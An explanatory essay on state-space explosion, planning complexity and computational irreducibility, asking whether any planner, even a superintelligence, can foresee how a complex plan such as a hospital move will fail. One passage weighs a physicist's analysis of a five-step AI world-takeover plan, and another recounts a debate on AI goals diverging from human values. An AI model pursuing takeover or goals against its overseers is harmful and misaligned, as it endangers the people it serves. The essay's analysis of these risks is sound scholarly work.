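# State-space explosion and whether any planner can foresee how a complex plan will fail

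## What it means to foresee the failures of a plan

State-space explosion is the growth in the number of conditions a system can be in as it gains parts. Each part multiplies the number, so a system with a few hundred parts has more possible conditions than any computer could list. Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to check chips and programs by searching through everything a design could do. A plan's possible conditions multiply in the same way, because each of its steps, people, machines, messages and outside circumstances may turn out as intended or not.

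People foresee only some of the ways a large plan could fail. This may be because they get tired, forget things and can hold only a few possibilities in mind at a time. It is harder to say whether a much better planner would also miss failures, even a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If the obstacle is the number of combinations, it may be the same for every planner.

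Suppose a hospital moves to a new building in one weekend. Its planners have listed 200 things that must be true: lift 3 runs, the pharmacy refrigerator is cold before the insulin arrives, the night nurses have badges for the new doors, the ambulance service has the new address, it does not snow. Each is a component, meaning any part of the plan that can be in more than one condition. To keep the counting easy, each component has two conditions, as planned or not as planned.

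Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that it moved 425 patients into a new building on a single Sunday in February. The move followed three indoor routes and took under eight hours, with a minute-by-minute plan that had taken a year to make. All the patients arrived safely. The hospital's own press release does not describe what went wrong along the way, but the move shows that state explosion does not prevent planners with ordinary human abilities from carrying out plans of roughly this size.

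### Counting the hospital move

A state specifies the condition of every component at one moment, and the state space is the set of all possible states. If each component has two possible conditions, two components give four states, three give eight, and 200 give 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this exponential growth the state explosion problem. Allowing only two conditions per component is a simplification that lowers the count. With three (on time, late, never), the hospital would have about 2.7 × 10^95 states.

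Most failures do not depend on the whole state, though. If the only lift wide enough for an intensive-care bed breaks down, the move stops, and it makes no difference who has a badge. An interaction of order t is a failure that needs particular conditions in t components at once. The broken lift is of order 1. A late pharmacy refrigerator together with an early insulin delivery is of order 2, since either alone would do no harm. The number of sets of t components among n is n!/(t!(n−t)!), and it behaves very differently from the number of states:

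| | 200 components | 400 components | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 19,900 | 79,800 | about 4 times |
| Triples | 1,313,400 | 10,586,800 | about 8 times |
| Sets of six | about 82 billion | about 5.5 trillion | about 66 times |
| States | about 1.6 × 10^60 | about 2.6 × 10^120 | about 1.6 × 10^60 times |

For any fixed t, the number of sets of t components grows polynomially with n, roughly as n to the power t, while the number of states grows exponentially. Each set has 2^t combinations of conditions, so the 19,900 pairs among 200 components give 79,600 cases. For a fixed t, 2^t is a constant factor, so the number of cases still grows polynomially. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would take about an hour and a half to check every combination of conditions in every set of six, and about 5 × 10^43 years to check every state.

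Much of the dispute is about how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. If the failures that wreck hospital moves need two, three or six particular conditions, a machine can examine every candidate combination. But if they commonly need fifty, there are about 4.5 × 10^47 sets to consider, and examining them all is nearly as impractical as listing the states.

In most of the 10^60 states, about half the components are off plan. A planner doesn't need to study these states to know that a weekend with a hundred separate failures would be bad. If each component had a 1 percent chance of going off plan, independently of the others, six or fewer would do so on about 99.6 percent of weekends. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since a snowstorm or a power cut pushes dozens of components off plan together, but the planner can then treat those failures as the result of a single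 event.

The order in which steps happen adds more possibilities. Suppose three teams work in parallel, one on patients, one on the pharmacy and one on the computers, and each has ten steps that it takes in a fixed order. An interleaving is one possible ordering of all thirty steps. Thirty steps have 30! orderings, but each team's steps can occur in only one of their 10! orders, so there are 30!/(10!)^3 interleavings, or about 5.6 × 10^12. With two teams there would be 184,756, so the third team multiplies the number by about thirty million. Nearly all of these orderings differ in ways that no patient would notice, such as whether a pharmacist labels a crate before or after a technician plugs in a printer. A few matter a good deal. For example, if the computer team switches over the drug-ordering system after the first ward has moved but before the pharmacy has, doctors will send orders to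 the new pharmacy before anyone is working there.

### Accidents that nobody anticipated

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of failures by combination in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999). He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he recounts that four things went wrong there, that the plant could have coped easily with any one of them, and that three had happened before. Perrow defines a system accident as one in which two or more failures, which can be quite small, interact in a way that the system's designers did not anticipate. The far more common component failure accident involves no such unexpected interaction. He expects system accidents where parts interact in unplanned or invisible ways and events follow one another too fast, or too rigidly, for anyone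 to intervene, and he counts hospitals among such systems. He calls these accidents "normal" because they belong to the nature of the system, but he considers them rare, and writes that even in the most complex systems the great majority of interactions are planned and visible.

This criterion is ambiguous in a way that matters for the question about superintelligence. Perrow's article describes interactions that designers *could not* anticipate, but the test in Psych Safety's summary of *Normal Accidents* is whether the designers *did* anticipate them. Accident reports can only show whether they did, which is the easier question. Whether engineers miss a combination depends on the team as well as the plant, so a better planner might have caught one that a particular team missed.

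The word "failure" poses a second difficulty, because accidents also happen when every part works but the parts interact unsafely (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Before a neonatal unit in Montreal moved to a new building, for example, staff found that the open doors of the birthing room blocked the way to the room where they stabilise newborns. Neither the doors nor the room had failed. An interaction is therefore defined in terms of conditions rather than broken parts, since something going "as planned" can be one of the conditions that interact.

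All the numbers above take the list of 200 components as given, but the doors show that such a list can be incomplete. Planners who never thought of the swing of a door as a component would not find it by checking every pair of listed components, or even every state. Perrow describes the problem in such cases as "just something that never occurred to the designers".

### Three senses of "cannot foresee"

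When people claim that nobody can foresee the failures of a complex plan, they may mean that nobody can list every failure, that no general method can decide whether a given failure is possible, or that nobody can know the outcome without running the process. People often treat these as one claim, but they have different grounds and rule out different things.

If foreseeing failures means listing them all, it is easy to grant that no planner can do it. Nobody will write down 10^60 states, and human planners don't get far even with combinations of two or three failures. *Mapping Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and Other Prospective Risk Analysis Approaches* (Galasso, Ruta and colleagues, 2026) describes failure mode and effects analysis, a standard tool in hospitals, as breaking a process into elementary steps and asking how each step could fail. For the example, that makes 200 questions.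 If a committee then spent one minute on each combination of components, the pairs would take about 332 hours, or eight working weeks, and the triples would take ten years.

But a planner can know something about a failure without having listed it. The sentence "if the lifts lose power, intensive-care patients stay where they are" covers every state in which the lifts have no power, which is half the state space, or about 8 × 10^59 states. Writing about real engineering, Dulac and colleagues concede that one usually cannot predict all accident scenarios in a complex system, but they reply that hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of them, and that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. The impossibility of listing every failure is therefore, by itself, a weaker result than it looks.

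The claim about deciding is more technical. A failure is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from the starting state. The hospital has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would answer the question eventually. What is in doubt is whether any method answers it in reasonable time for every plan that one might hand it. (For programs with unlimited memory the situation is worse. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, no method at all can decide in every case whether such a program ever reaches a given point.)

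Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A method counts as fast if that growth is polynomial. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. Suppose a planner has a few hundred rules about the hospital, such as "lift 2 or lift 3 is running" and "if it snows, the second ambulance is late", and must determine whether any state obeys them all and still leaves a ventilated patient without oxygen. Checking a proposed state is quick, but finding one may take a long search. This problem is among the hardest in NP, because a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

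PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably more. Reachability is in PSPACE when components can change back and forth, as when beds are freed for the next patient and lifts break down and recover. The shortest route to the failure may then pass through so many states that the route, which would prove the failure is reachable, is too long to write out. The search still needs to keep only a few hundred states in memory at a time. If every step happens at most once, the route is short and the problem is in NP.

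Results of this kind establish worst-case hardness, meaning that every general method is slow on some instances. They usually assume that a conjecture like the one about NP is true. They do not establish which instances are hard, or whether a hospital move is one of them. Model checking is the automatic search of a formal model for any state or sequence that breaks a requirement. In his lecture *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Edmund Clarke notes that state explosion is impossible to avoid in the worst case, but that engineers now use clever data structures and search algorithms to verify systems with astronomical numbers of states.

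The claim about running the process concerns a single course of events rather than a search among possibilities. Even if every condition at the start of the weekend is fixed, the length of the queue at lift 3 at four on Sunday afternoon depends on every delay since Saturday morning. There may be no way to work it out with substantially less work than following the delays one after another, a property called computational irreducibility. Hospitals do run parts of the process in advance. *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* (Moussa, Larone Juneau and colleagues, 2025) describes staged emergencies in the Montreal unit's new rooms, involving 108 staff and 24 parents. The planners had already worked through life-size mock-ups and tabletop exercises, but the staged emergencies revealed 89 threats to patient safety, 68 of which the hospital fixed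 before the move. *The Business Case for Simulation-based Hospital Design Testing* (Colman, Chelette and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise for a children's hospital, in which 146 scenarios in a full-scale cardboard model inside a warehouse revealed 722 potential problems with the design.

These numbers are better evidence that people miss things than that some failures can be found only by running the plan. The staff found these threats by running the process, but they could have been found beforehand. Anyone with the floor plan and a ruler could have worked out that the birthing-room doors would block the way. Someone could also have noticed that two intercom messages in Montreal, one calling a nurse and the other a respiratory therapist, sounded too alike for staff to tell apart. We also cannot work out how many threats a rehearsal missed from the number it found.

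None of the three claims implies the others. Two hundred light switches with no wiring between them have 2^200 states, more than anyone can list, but every state is reachable and it is easy to predict what each switch will do. A process with no choices and no parallel teams has only one course to list, but there may be no way to learn how it ends without following it through. The size of the state space therefore isn't enough to show that the weekend is unpredictable.

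There are three main positions on what this means for a very capable planner. The first is that the limit applies to every planner, because the number of states and the need to run certain processes are facts about the plan and the world that intelligence can't change. The second is that hardness results concern general methods and worst cases, so a planner clever enough to use the structure of its particular plan can find most of the failures that matter. The third is that good planners mostly correct failures instead of foreseeing them. On this view, they follow a closed-loop plan, changing later steps as they observe results, rather than an open-loop plan, which fixes every step in advance.

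## The case from combinatorial growth

The argument that every planner faces the same limit is that each added component multiplies the number of states, and no planner has unlimited time. One objection is that a clever planner doesn't need to list states at all. The following version of the argument takes this objection into account.

1. A large real plan has hundreds of components or more, and each can be in at least two conditions.
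2. With n components there are at least 2^n states, and in most of them the plan has failed.
3. A planner can be certain of having found every failure only by examining every state, or by using a shortcut, meaning a method that gives the same guarantee with far less work.
4. Physics limits how many operations any computer can perform, and 2^n passes that limit once n reaches a few hundred.
5. No shortcut works quickly for plans in general, and a plan that involves people, machines and weather isn't one of the special kinds for which a shortcut exists.
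6. Greater intelligence changes neither the number of states, nor the laws of physics, nor the theorems about shortcuts.
7. Therefore any planner who carries out a large plan, superintelligent or not, leaves some of its possible failures unexamined.

Most of the dispute is about premise 5, which combines a mathematical claim about plans in general with an empirical claim about real ones. Mathematicians can prove things about plans in general, but finding out what real plans are like requires examining them.

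### The physical limit

Each added two-state component doubles the work of a planner that checks states one at a time. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the planner handle only about ten more components in the same time. A computer that checks a billion states a second takes 13 days to check every state of a system with 50 components, and one a thousand times faster takes about as long for 60.

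Computers keep improving, but physics limits how much computing there could ever be. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2002) calculated an upper bound in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd used this to find the maximum rate for all the matter in the observable universe, then multiplied it by the age of the universe. He arrived at about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits. Running many processors in parallel doesn't raise the total, because splitting a fixed supply of energy among them slows each one in proportion.

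Four hundred components with two conditions each have 2^400 states, or about 2.6 × 10^120. At one operation per state, the universe could not have gone through them all in its entire history. Lloyd's figures are heavily rounded, so 400 is only roughly the point where the number of states matches the number of operations, but at 450 components the states outnumber the operations by a factor of more than 10^15. Memory runs out sooner, because a planner with 300 components would need all the bits that the matter in the universe can hold just to store one bit per state, such as a mark for "safe" or "failed".

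Lloyd also estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations. That is enough to go through every state of a system with 104 components. Replacing those computers with the entire universe multiplies the operations by about 5 × 10^88, but the number of components that can be covered this way doesn't quite quadruple.

Lloyd's limit also applies to quantum computers, but a quantum computer can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps. This would raise the ceiling from about 400 components to about 800, which is still too low for a plan with several thousand.

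### Planning problems without a shortcut

Listing states is the crudest method, so these numbers matter only if better methods also run into trouble. The theory of automated planning provides evidence that they do.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied one of the simplest versions of the problem. STRIPS is a formal planning language from 1971. A STRIPS problem consists of a list of conditions that are each true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, which are the possible steps. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold for the step to have any effect, and postconditions, which the step makes true or false. In the hospital, the operator for moving a ventilated patient might have the preconditions that lift 3 is running and the new room is ready, and the postconditions that the patient is in the new room and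 the old bed is free. The planner knows the starting state completely, every step has one predictable result, and the only question is whether some sequence of steps reaches the goal. If the goal is replaced with a failure and mishaps are included among the operators, the question becomes whether that failure is reachable.

Bylander proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it belongs to PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. To show that it belongs there, he cuts the plan in half. Suppose one wants to know whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another. One can try every state as the halfway point, and for each ask whether N/2 steps lead to it and N/2 steps lead on from it. Repeated halving comes down to single steps after about log2 N rounds, which for the hospital is at most 200, and this is why the search has to hold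 so few states in memory. (The shortest plan always has fewer than 2^n steps, because a longer one would visit some state twice and could leave out the loop.)

For the other half of the proof, Bylander showed how to translate any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory into a planning problem. The program's memory cells become conditions, each of its moves becomes a few operators, and a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A fast general planner could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

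The problem stays this hard even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two postconditions, so the difficulty doesn't depend on complicated operators. If operators can make conditions true but never undo them, the problem is only as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Bylander found fast methods only under much tighter restrictions, for example when operators have no preconditions. He notes that the results don't depend on how the planner works, including whether it deliberates, reacts or reasons from past cases. This supports the claim that a superintelligence would face the same limit. But he also accepts methods that solve most instances instead of all of them, and he cites his own work showing that most instances are easy under certain assumptions about which ones come up.

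In real plans, nobody knows the starting state completely, and steps can turn out in more than one way. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) considers a planner who must fix one sequence of steps in advance, observes nothing while carrying it out, and has no probabilities for the possible outcomes. The sequence has to succeed whatever happens. The paper's motivating cases are actions whose workings are too complex to model and settings where other agents act on their own. An ambulance crossing a city on moving day involves both.

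This planner has to track the set of all states the world might be in, called a belief state, rather than a single state. If it doesn't know whether the refrigerator is cold or whether the badges have arrived, its next step has to work in all four possible states. With n components there are 2^n states and 2^(2^n) sets of states. Three components give 8 states and 256 sets. Nine give 512 states and about 1.3 × 10^154 sets, far more than Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe could have performed. Haslum and Jonsson proved that this planning problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

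Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, settled a case closer to real life. Here the planner sees part of what is going on and can write a plan with branches, such as "if the refrigerator is warm, hold back the insulin". Rintanen traces the difficulty to two sources. A planner who can't see the whole present state has to work with belief states, and this raises the memory required exponentially. Uncertain outcomes add branching, because the plan needs an answer ready for everything that might happen, and then an answer for everything that might happen after that. A planner with both problems faces the hardest version:

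| What the planner sees | Results of a step | Form of the plan | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, from the start | One | Fixed sequence | PSPACE-complete |
| The whole present state | Several | Branching | EXP-complete |
| Nothing during the plan | Several | Fixed sequence | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the present state | Several | Branching | 2-EXP-complete |

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. 2-EXP allows doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2^n). Computer scientists have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for the hardest problems in EXP or the two larger classes, so the hardness of planning with uncertainty doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

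All of these versions require certain success, but finding a plan with a 95 percent chance of success is in general no easier. Rintanen reports that if the planner has probabilities but no observations, no method can decide in every case whether some plan reaches a given chance of success. Adding steps may keep raising the chance a little, and there is no general limit to how many steps it could take. The question becomes decidable again if the length of the plan has an exponential limit.

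Deciding only the next step doesn't help in general either. According to the lecture slides *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning*, choosing a first step that meets some standard, such as guaranteed success, is equivalent to determining whether any complete plan meets that standard.

Much of this difficulty, though, comes from extremely long plans. A hospital move has perhaps a few thousand steps, far fewer than 2^200. Haslum and Jonsson point out that the problem is easier when plans are limited to polynomial length. The version without observation is then in PSPACE, and the version with complete information is only as hard as the hardest problems in NP. For plans short enough to carry out, the theory therefore supports a weaker claim. Nobody knows a fast method that works on all of them, and most researchers expect that none exists.

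### An example from physics

A computational physicist has applied this kind of reasoning to materials in an essay on what a superintelligence could and couldn't work out. The main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Physicists know that the Schrödinger equation governs it, so for an ideal crystal the only obstacle is the computation.

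Because every electron affects every other, nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. An exact solution, called the wavefunction, has a term for every joint arrangement of all the electrons. With 10 points along each of the three dimensions of space, each electron has 10^3 possible positions. The 28 electrons in one sodium and one chlorine atom of table salt then have (10^3)^28, or 10^84, possible arrangements, and writing down the wavefunction would take a term for each. A thousand electrons would require 10^3000 terms. This is state explosion, with each electron as a component that has a thousand possible conditions.

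Physicists therefore use approximations. A simple one called LDA treats the electrons roughly as a uniform soup, and its running time grows as N^3, where N is the number of electrons. A more careful one called GW has a running time that grows as N^4. The essay compares them on a supercomputer with 128 cores, assuming for simplicity that they differ only in how they scale:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
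|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The slower method is much more accurate. LDA often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more. In a comparison published in 2006, the most thorough form of GW was occasionally exact, but it was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. According to the essay, no current method can guarantee an error below 1 percent for an arbitrary material. The physicist says this doesn't prove that a better method is impossible, and neither counts on machine learning to provide one nor rules it out.

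Even an exact solution would not give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon, because that depends on its impurities and temperature, which somebody would have to measure. The essay also describes an AI that has to guess a password from its conversations with the person who set it. The password is the name of that person's first cat, but a stranger named the cat, so the conversations contain almost no clues. Missing information limits a planner as firmly as state explosion does, but it is a separate limit that more computing cannot reduce.

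The physicist then considers a much-discussed plan of five technological steps by which an AI might take over the world. A step counts as computable if the AI could carry it out in the first few tries with almost no experiments. Some steps depend on approximate models that themselves rest on other approximate models, and the physicist puts the chance that at least one step is not computable at above 99 percent. This estimate is less bold than it sounds, because if each step had an independent 60 percent chance of not being computable, the chance that at least one was not would be about 99 percent.

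The figure is also a guess. The physicist describes the judgments about individual steps as impressions and admits to not knowing any step's computational complexity. The physicist concludes that this plan, and perhaps many like it, would need a lot of experimenting along the way, but does not claim that takeover is impossible.

### What more computing buys

In a blog post from early 2014, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam had used similar reasoning against the idea that an AI could raise itself to godlike intelligence almost overnight. Naam argued that most interesting problems become harder much faster than they become bigger. Chemists, for example, have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but still find it hard to model molecules. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its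 intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes this argument at length to reject it, and Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replies that nobody knows the relevant quantities precisely enough.

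A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, raises the possibility that designing machines is like chess, where exponential improvements in the computer bring only linear improvements in play. It adds that we can't know for sure. The uncertainty matters, because the gain from a bigger computer depends heavily on how the work grows with the size of the problem:

| Work grows as | A thousandfold increase in computing | A trillionfold increase |
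|---|---|---|
| N^2 | Problems about 32 times larger | A million times larger |
| N^3 | 10 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
| N^4 | Nearly 6 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| 2^N | About 10 more components | About 40 more components |

Polynomial growth is weak support for the claim that all planners reach their limit at about the same system size. A planner with a trillion times our computing power could apply an N^4 method to systems a thousand times larger than we can manage. Its advantage shrinks to about forty more components only if the work grows exponentially, doubling with each component added. The work of foreseeing failures grows exponentially if the planner has to search through all the combinations.

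### From unexamined to dangerous

Even a superintelligence cannot check every state of a plan with several hundred components before it acts, and it cannot count on a fast method for working out whether any given plan could fail.

But the failures a planner leaves unexamined may all be unlikely. If each of 400 components has the same made-up, independent 1 percent chance of going off plan as in the hospital example, ten or fewer will do so about 99.7 percent of the time. There are about 2.6 × 10^19 states with ten or fewer components off plan, so a thousand computers that each check a billion states a second could check them all in ten months. They would have examined only about one in 10^101 of all possible states, but those states would account for nearly all of the probability. Failures with a common cause would make a real planner do worse, but the share of states a planner has examined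 is still a very poor guide to the share of the risk that remains.

A failure that nobody examined in advance need not be disastrous. If a nurse's badge doesn't work and the printer that makes new badges is also broken, the hospital may never have considered that combination, but the nurse just waits ten minutes at a door. The number of possible states is therefore not enough to predict that a plan will end in disaster. That would also require knowing how common serious failures are among the combinations a good planner leaves out, and whether the planner could recover from them in time.

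## The case from computational irreducibility and chaos

A planner who follows only the one course of events that will happen avoids state explosion but still faces two obstacles. One is computational irreducibility, which means there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run the process. The other is chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the starting conditions grow until the forecast is worthless. A faster computer helps with irreducibility but hardly at all with chaos.

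### Rules with and without shortcuts

The standard examples of irreducibility are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, called elementary, the cells form a single row and each is either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, elementary rules. The eight results, read as a binary number, give the rule its name:

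| Cell and its neighbours now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut. A cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now, so a solid stretch of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. We can therefore tell, without writing out 500 rows, that a stretch of 1,001 cells will shrink to a single cell after 500 steps.

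Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated, but a row with a single 1 in it soon grows into a pattern that seems random, and nobody knows a way to find the millionth row that is much quicker than computing the rows before it. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram came across such rules in the early 1980s, when he had expected simple rules to behave simply. In the Wolfram Institute's *Charting a Course for "Complexity"*, he recalls that by 1985 he had concluded that, for most simple programs, one can know the rules completely and still have to do an irreducible amount of computation to find out what they lead to.

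For rule 30 this is a conjecture. The elementary rule with a proof is rule 110, which is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A method that could always jump far ahead in rule 110 could therefore do the same in every other computation, but computer scientists have proved that some computations allow no such jump. Like the hardness results for planning, this is a worst-case result, and some starting rows are easy to predict. For example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s forever.

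Wolfram extends the idea to the natural world through his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. If so, a brain or a superintelligence is one more such process, and it can't systematically skip the steps that a natural process goes through. The principle is a hypothesis that Wolfram supports with decades of experiments on simple programs.

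Even if the principle is true, a planner may still be able to learn an outcome before it happens. Irreducibility sets a minimum amount of computation, but a computer may do that computation much faster than the process unfolds in the world. Suppose lift 3 makes a trip every two minutes, and simulating one trip takes a million operations. A computer that performs a billion operations a second can simulate the lift's whole 48-hour weekend, 1,440 trips, in about a second and a half. Even if the queue is irreducible, the planner would know its length at four on Sunday before the first patient left on Saturday, provided that the simulation included everything that affects it. The simulation would be too slow only if the process did as much computing as the planner's hardware can do in the same time. That isn't true of a lift, but it may be true of the air over a city in full molecular detail,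 or of another computer as fast as the planner's.

### Wolfram on what AI can foresee

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram argued that irreducibility makes it harder to predict how the history of AI itself will unfold. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he asked whether AI could eventually answer every scientific question, and replied "inevitably and firmly no". He wrote that an AI would have to be "infinitely smarter" than a natural process to jump ahead of it.

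In an experiment described in the same essay, Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how one cellular automaton behaves. The network was given the top half of each pattern and had to continue it. It mostly got the simple parts right but the complicated parts only vaguely right, and once a prediction went slightly wrong, everything after it got worse. More training helped, though Wolfram thought it probably wouldn't help much further. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the network was tiny compared with the language models of its day and its failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that there is none. Wolfram also says that an AI that could simply apply the automaton's rule would have predicted everything.

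In *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, an interview with Mangu-Ward (2024), Wolfram said that people can restrict an AI until it does only what they can predict, but then "it can't do very much".

That November, Wolfram spent more than four hours discussing AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival. The podcast description for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) lists irreducibility among the topics, both as a limit on intelligence and in connection with probabilistic prediction. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged risks, but questioned whether such systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. According to a listener's summary, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, Wolfram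 also said that he has long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter than he is too. Irreducibility doesn't obviously favour either man's position, because it would limit both what a dangerous AI could foresee and what people could foresee about the AI.

Wolfram addresses unforeseen failures most directly in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), which looks for bugs in Turing machines. These are minimal models of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one cell at a time according to a short table of rules. One machine with three internal states seems to add 1 to the number on the tape. It is right for inputs 0 to 6, but for 7 it gives 9. Another is right up to 14 but gives 20 for 15, and a four-state machine is right up to 62 but gives 72 for 63. Wolfram concludes that if a program is irreducible, nobody can be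 sure what it will do in a case they haven't run. He expects AI to find some of the bugs but not to eliminate them.

These bugs are less mysterious than they look. The first machine fails exactly when the input's binary form ends in three 1s, as 7 (111) does, and Wolfram traces the fault to extra moves the head makes on its way back along the tape. The numbers 15 and 63 also consist entirely of 1s in binary. Adding 1 to such a number means carrying through every digit, so a tester who thought about how addition works would probably try these inputs early. Other examples in the essay have no such explanation. One short expression in a very simple programming language keeps producing output with no sign of stopping, then stops after 137,356,329 steps.

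Wolfram also argues that a program whose behaviour we could foresee completely would not be worth running, since we could just write down the answer. But we can be sure that a program will succeed without knowing its answer. For example, we can know that a sorting program will put any list of names into alphabetical order, even if we don't know which name will come first.

One of Wolfram's own examples supports this point, a three-colour cellular automaton meant to double the width of any block of cells. The pattern it makes along the way looks disorderly, and the time it takes to settle varies irregularly with the size of the block. Wolfram nevertheless shows that the automaton never fails. The pattern's outer edge either stays in place or moves inward, so the disorder can't spread. The edge could stop permanently only if the pattern inside died out, and the rule makes this impossible, so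 the edge keeps moving inward until none of the pattern is left.

He calls such predictable aspects "pockets of computational reducibility" and says that every irreducible process has infinitely many of them. A planner may be able to guarantee a desired property if it lies in one of these pockets, so it matters a great deal whether success tends to lie in one.

### Leaving out the detail

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an elementary cellular automaton whose details are hard to predict might behave more simply when viewed at a larger scale. They used coarse-graining: they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked only at every Tth step.

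Call the original rule A, the coarse rule B and the summary C. The coarse rule is acceptable only if, for every starting row a and every number of coarse steps t,

C(A^(Tt)(a)) = B^t(C(a)).

On the left, someone runs the detailed system for T × t steps and then summarises the result. On the right, someone summarises the starting row and then runs the coarse rule for t steps. If the two always agree, a person can predict the summary perfectly without seeing any individual cell.

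To find such rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of N cells and computed the middle block that each possible row of three blocks produces after N steps. They then chose which block patterns to treat as the same. A grouping works if any two rows that match block by block under it also produce matching middle blocks. If a single pair of rows broke this condition, they tried another grouping or block size.

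The physicists succeeded with 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules related to them by symmetry. They don't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Complexity alone doesn't explain the failures, because rule 154 belongs to a class with fairly simple, repetitive behaviour.

The figure of 240 makes the world sound more predictable than the experiment shows, because a coarse rule can satisfy the condition and still be about as complex as the original. Rule 105, for example, becomes rule 150. One coarse version of rule 110, using blocks of six cells, only reduces the 64 possible block patterns to 63. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore call a system predictable only if it or some coarse version of it is reducible.

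Their best example is rule 146, which looks random and may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. They divided its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, which has the obvious shortcut. This works because under rule 146, as the table of rules above shows, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, so solid stretches of 1s shrink just as they do under rule 128.

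But this summary leaves out nearly everything that happens. In a random starting row with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, one block in eight has the value 1. After one coarse step the proportion is one in 512, and after two it is one in 32,768. The coarse picture is soon almost entirely 0s, while the cells underneath continue their complicated pattern. The summary can be used to predict perfectly how long a solid stretch will last, but it doesn't help predict the rest of the pattern.

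Rule 110 is an even more extreme case, and it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld call proven irreducible. Under this rule, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of five and gave a block the value 1 if it contained that sequence and 0 otherwise. After one coarse step every block is 0 and stays 0, which is the behaviour of rule 0. They describe these dynamics as trivial. The prediction is true of an irreducible system, but it only rules out one sequence.

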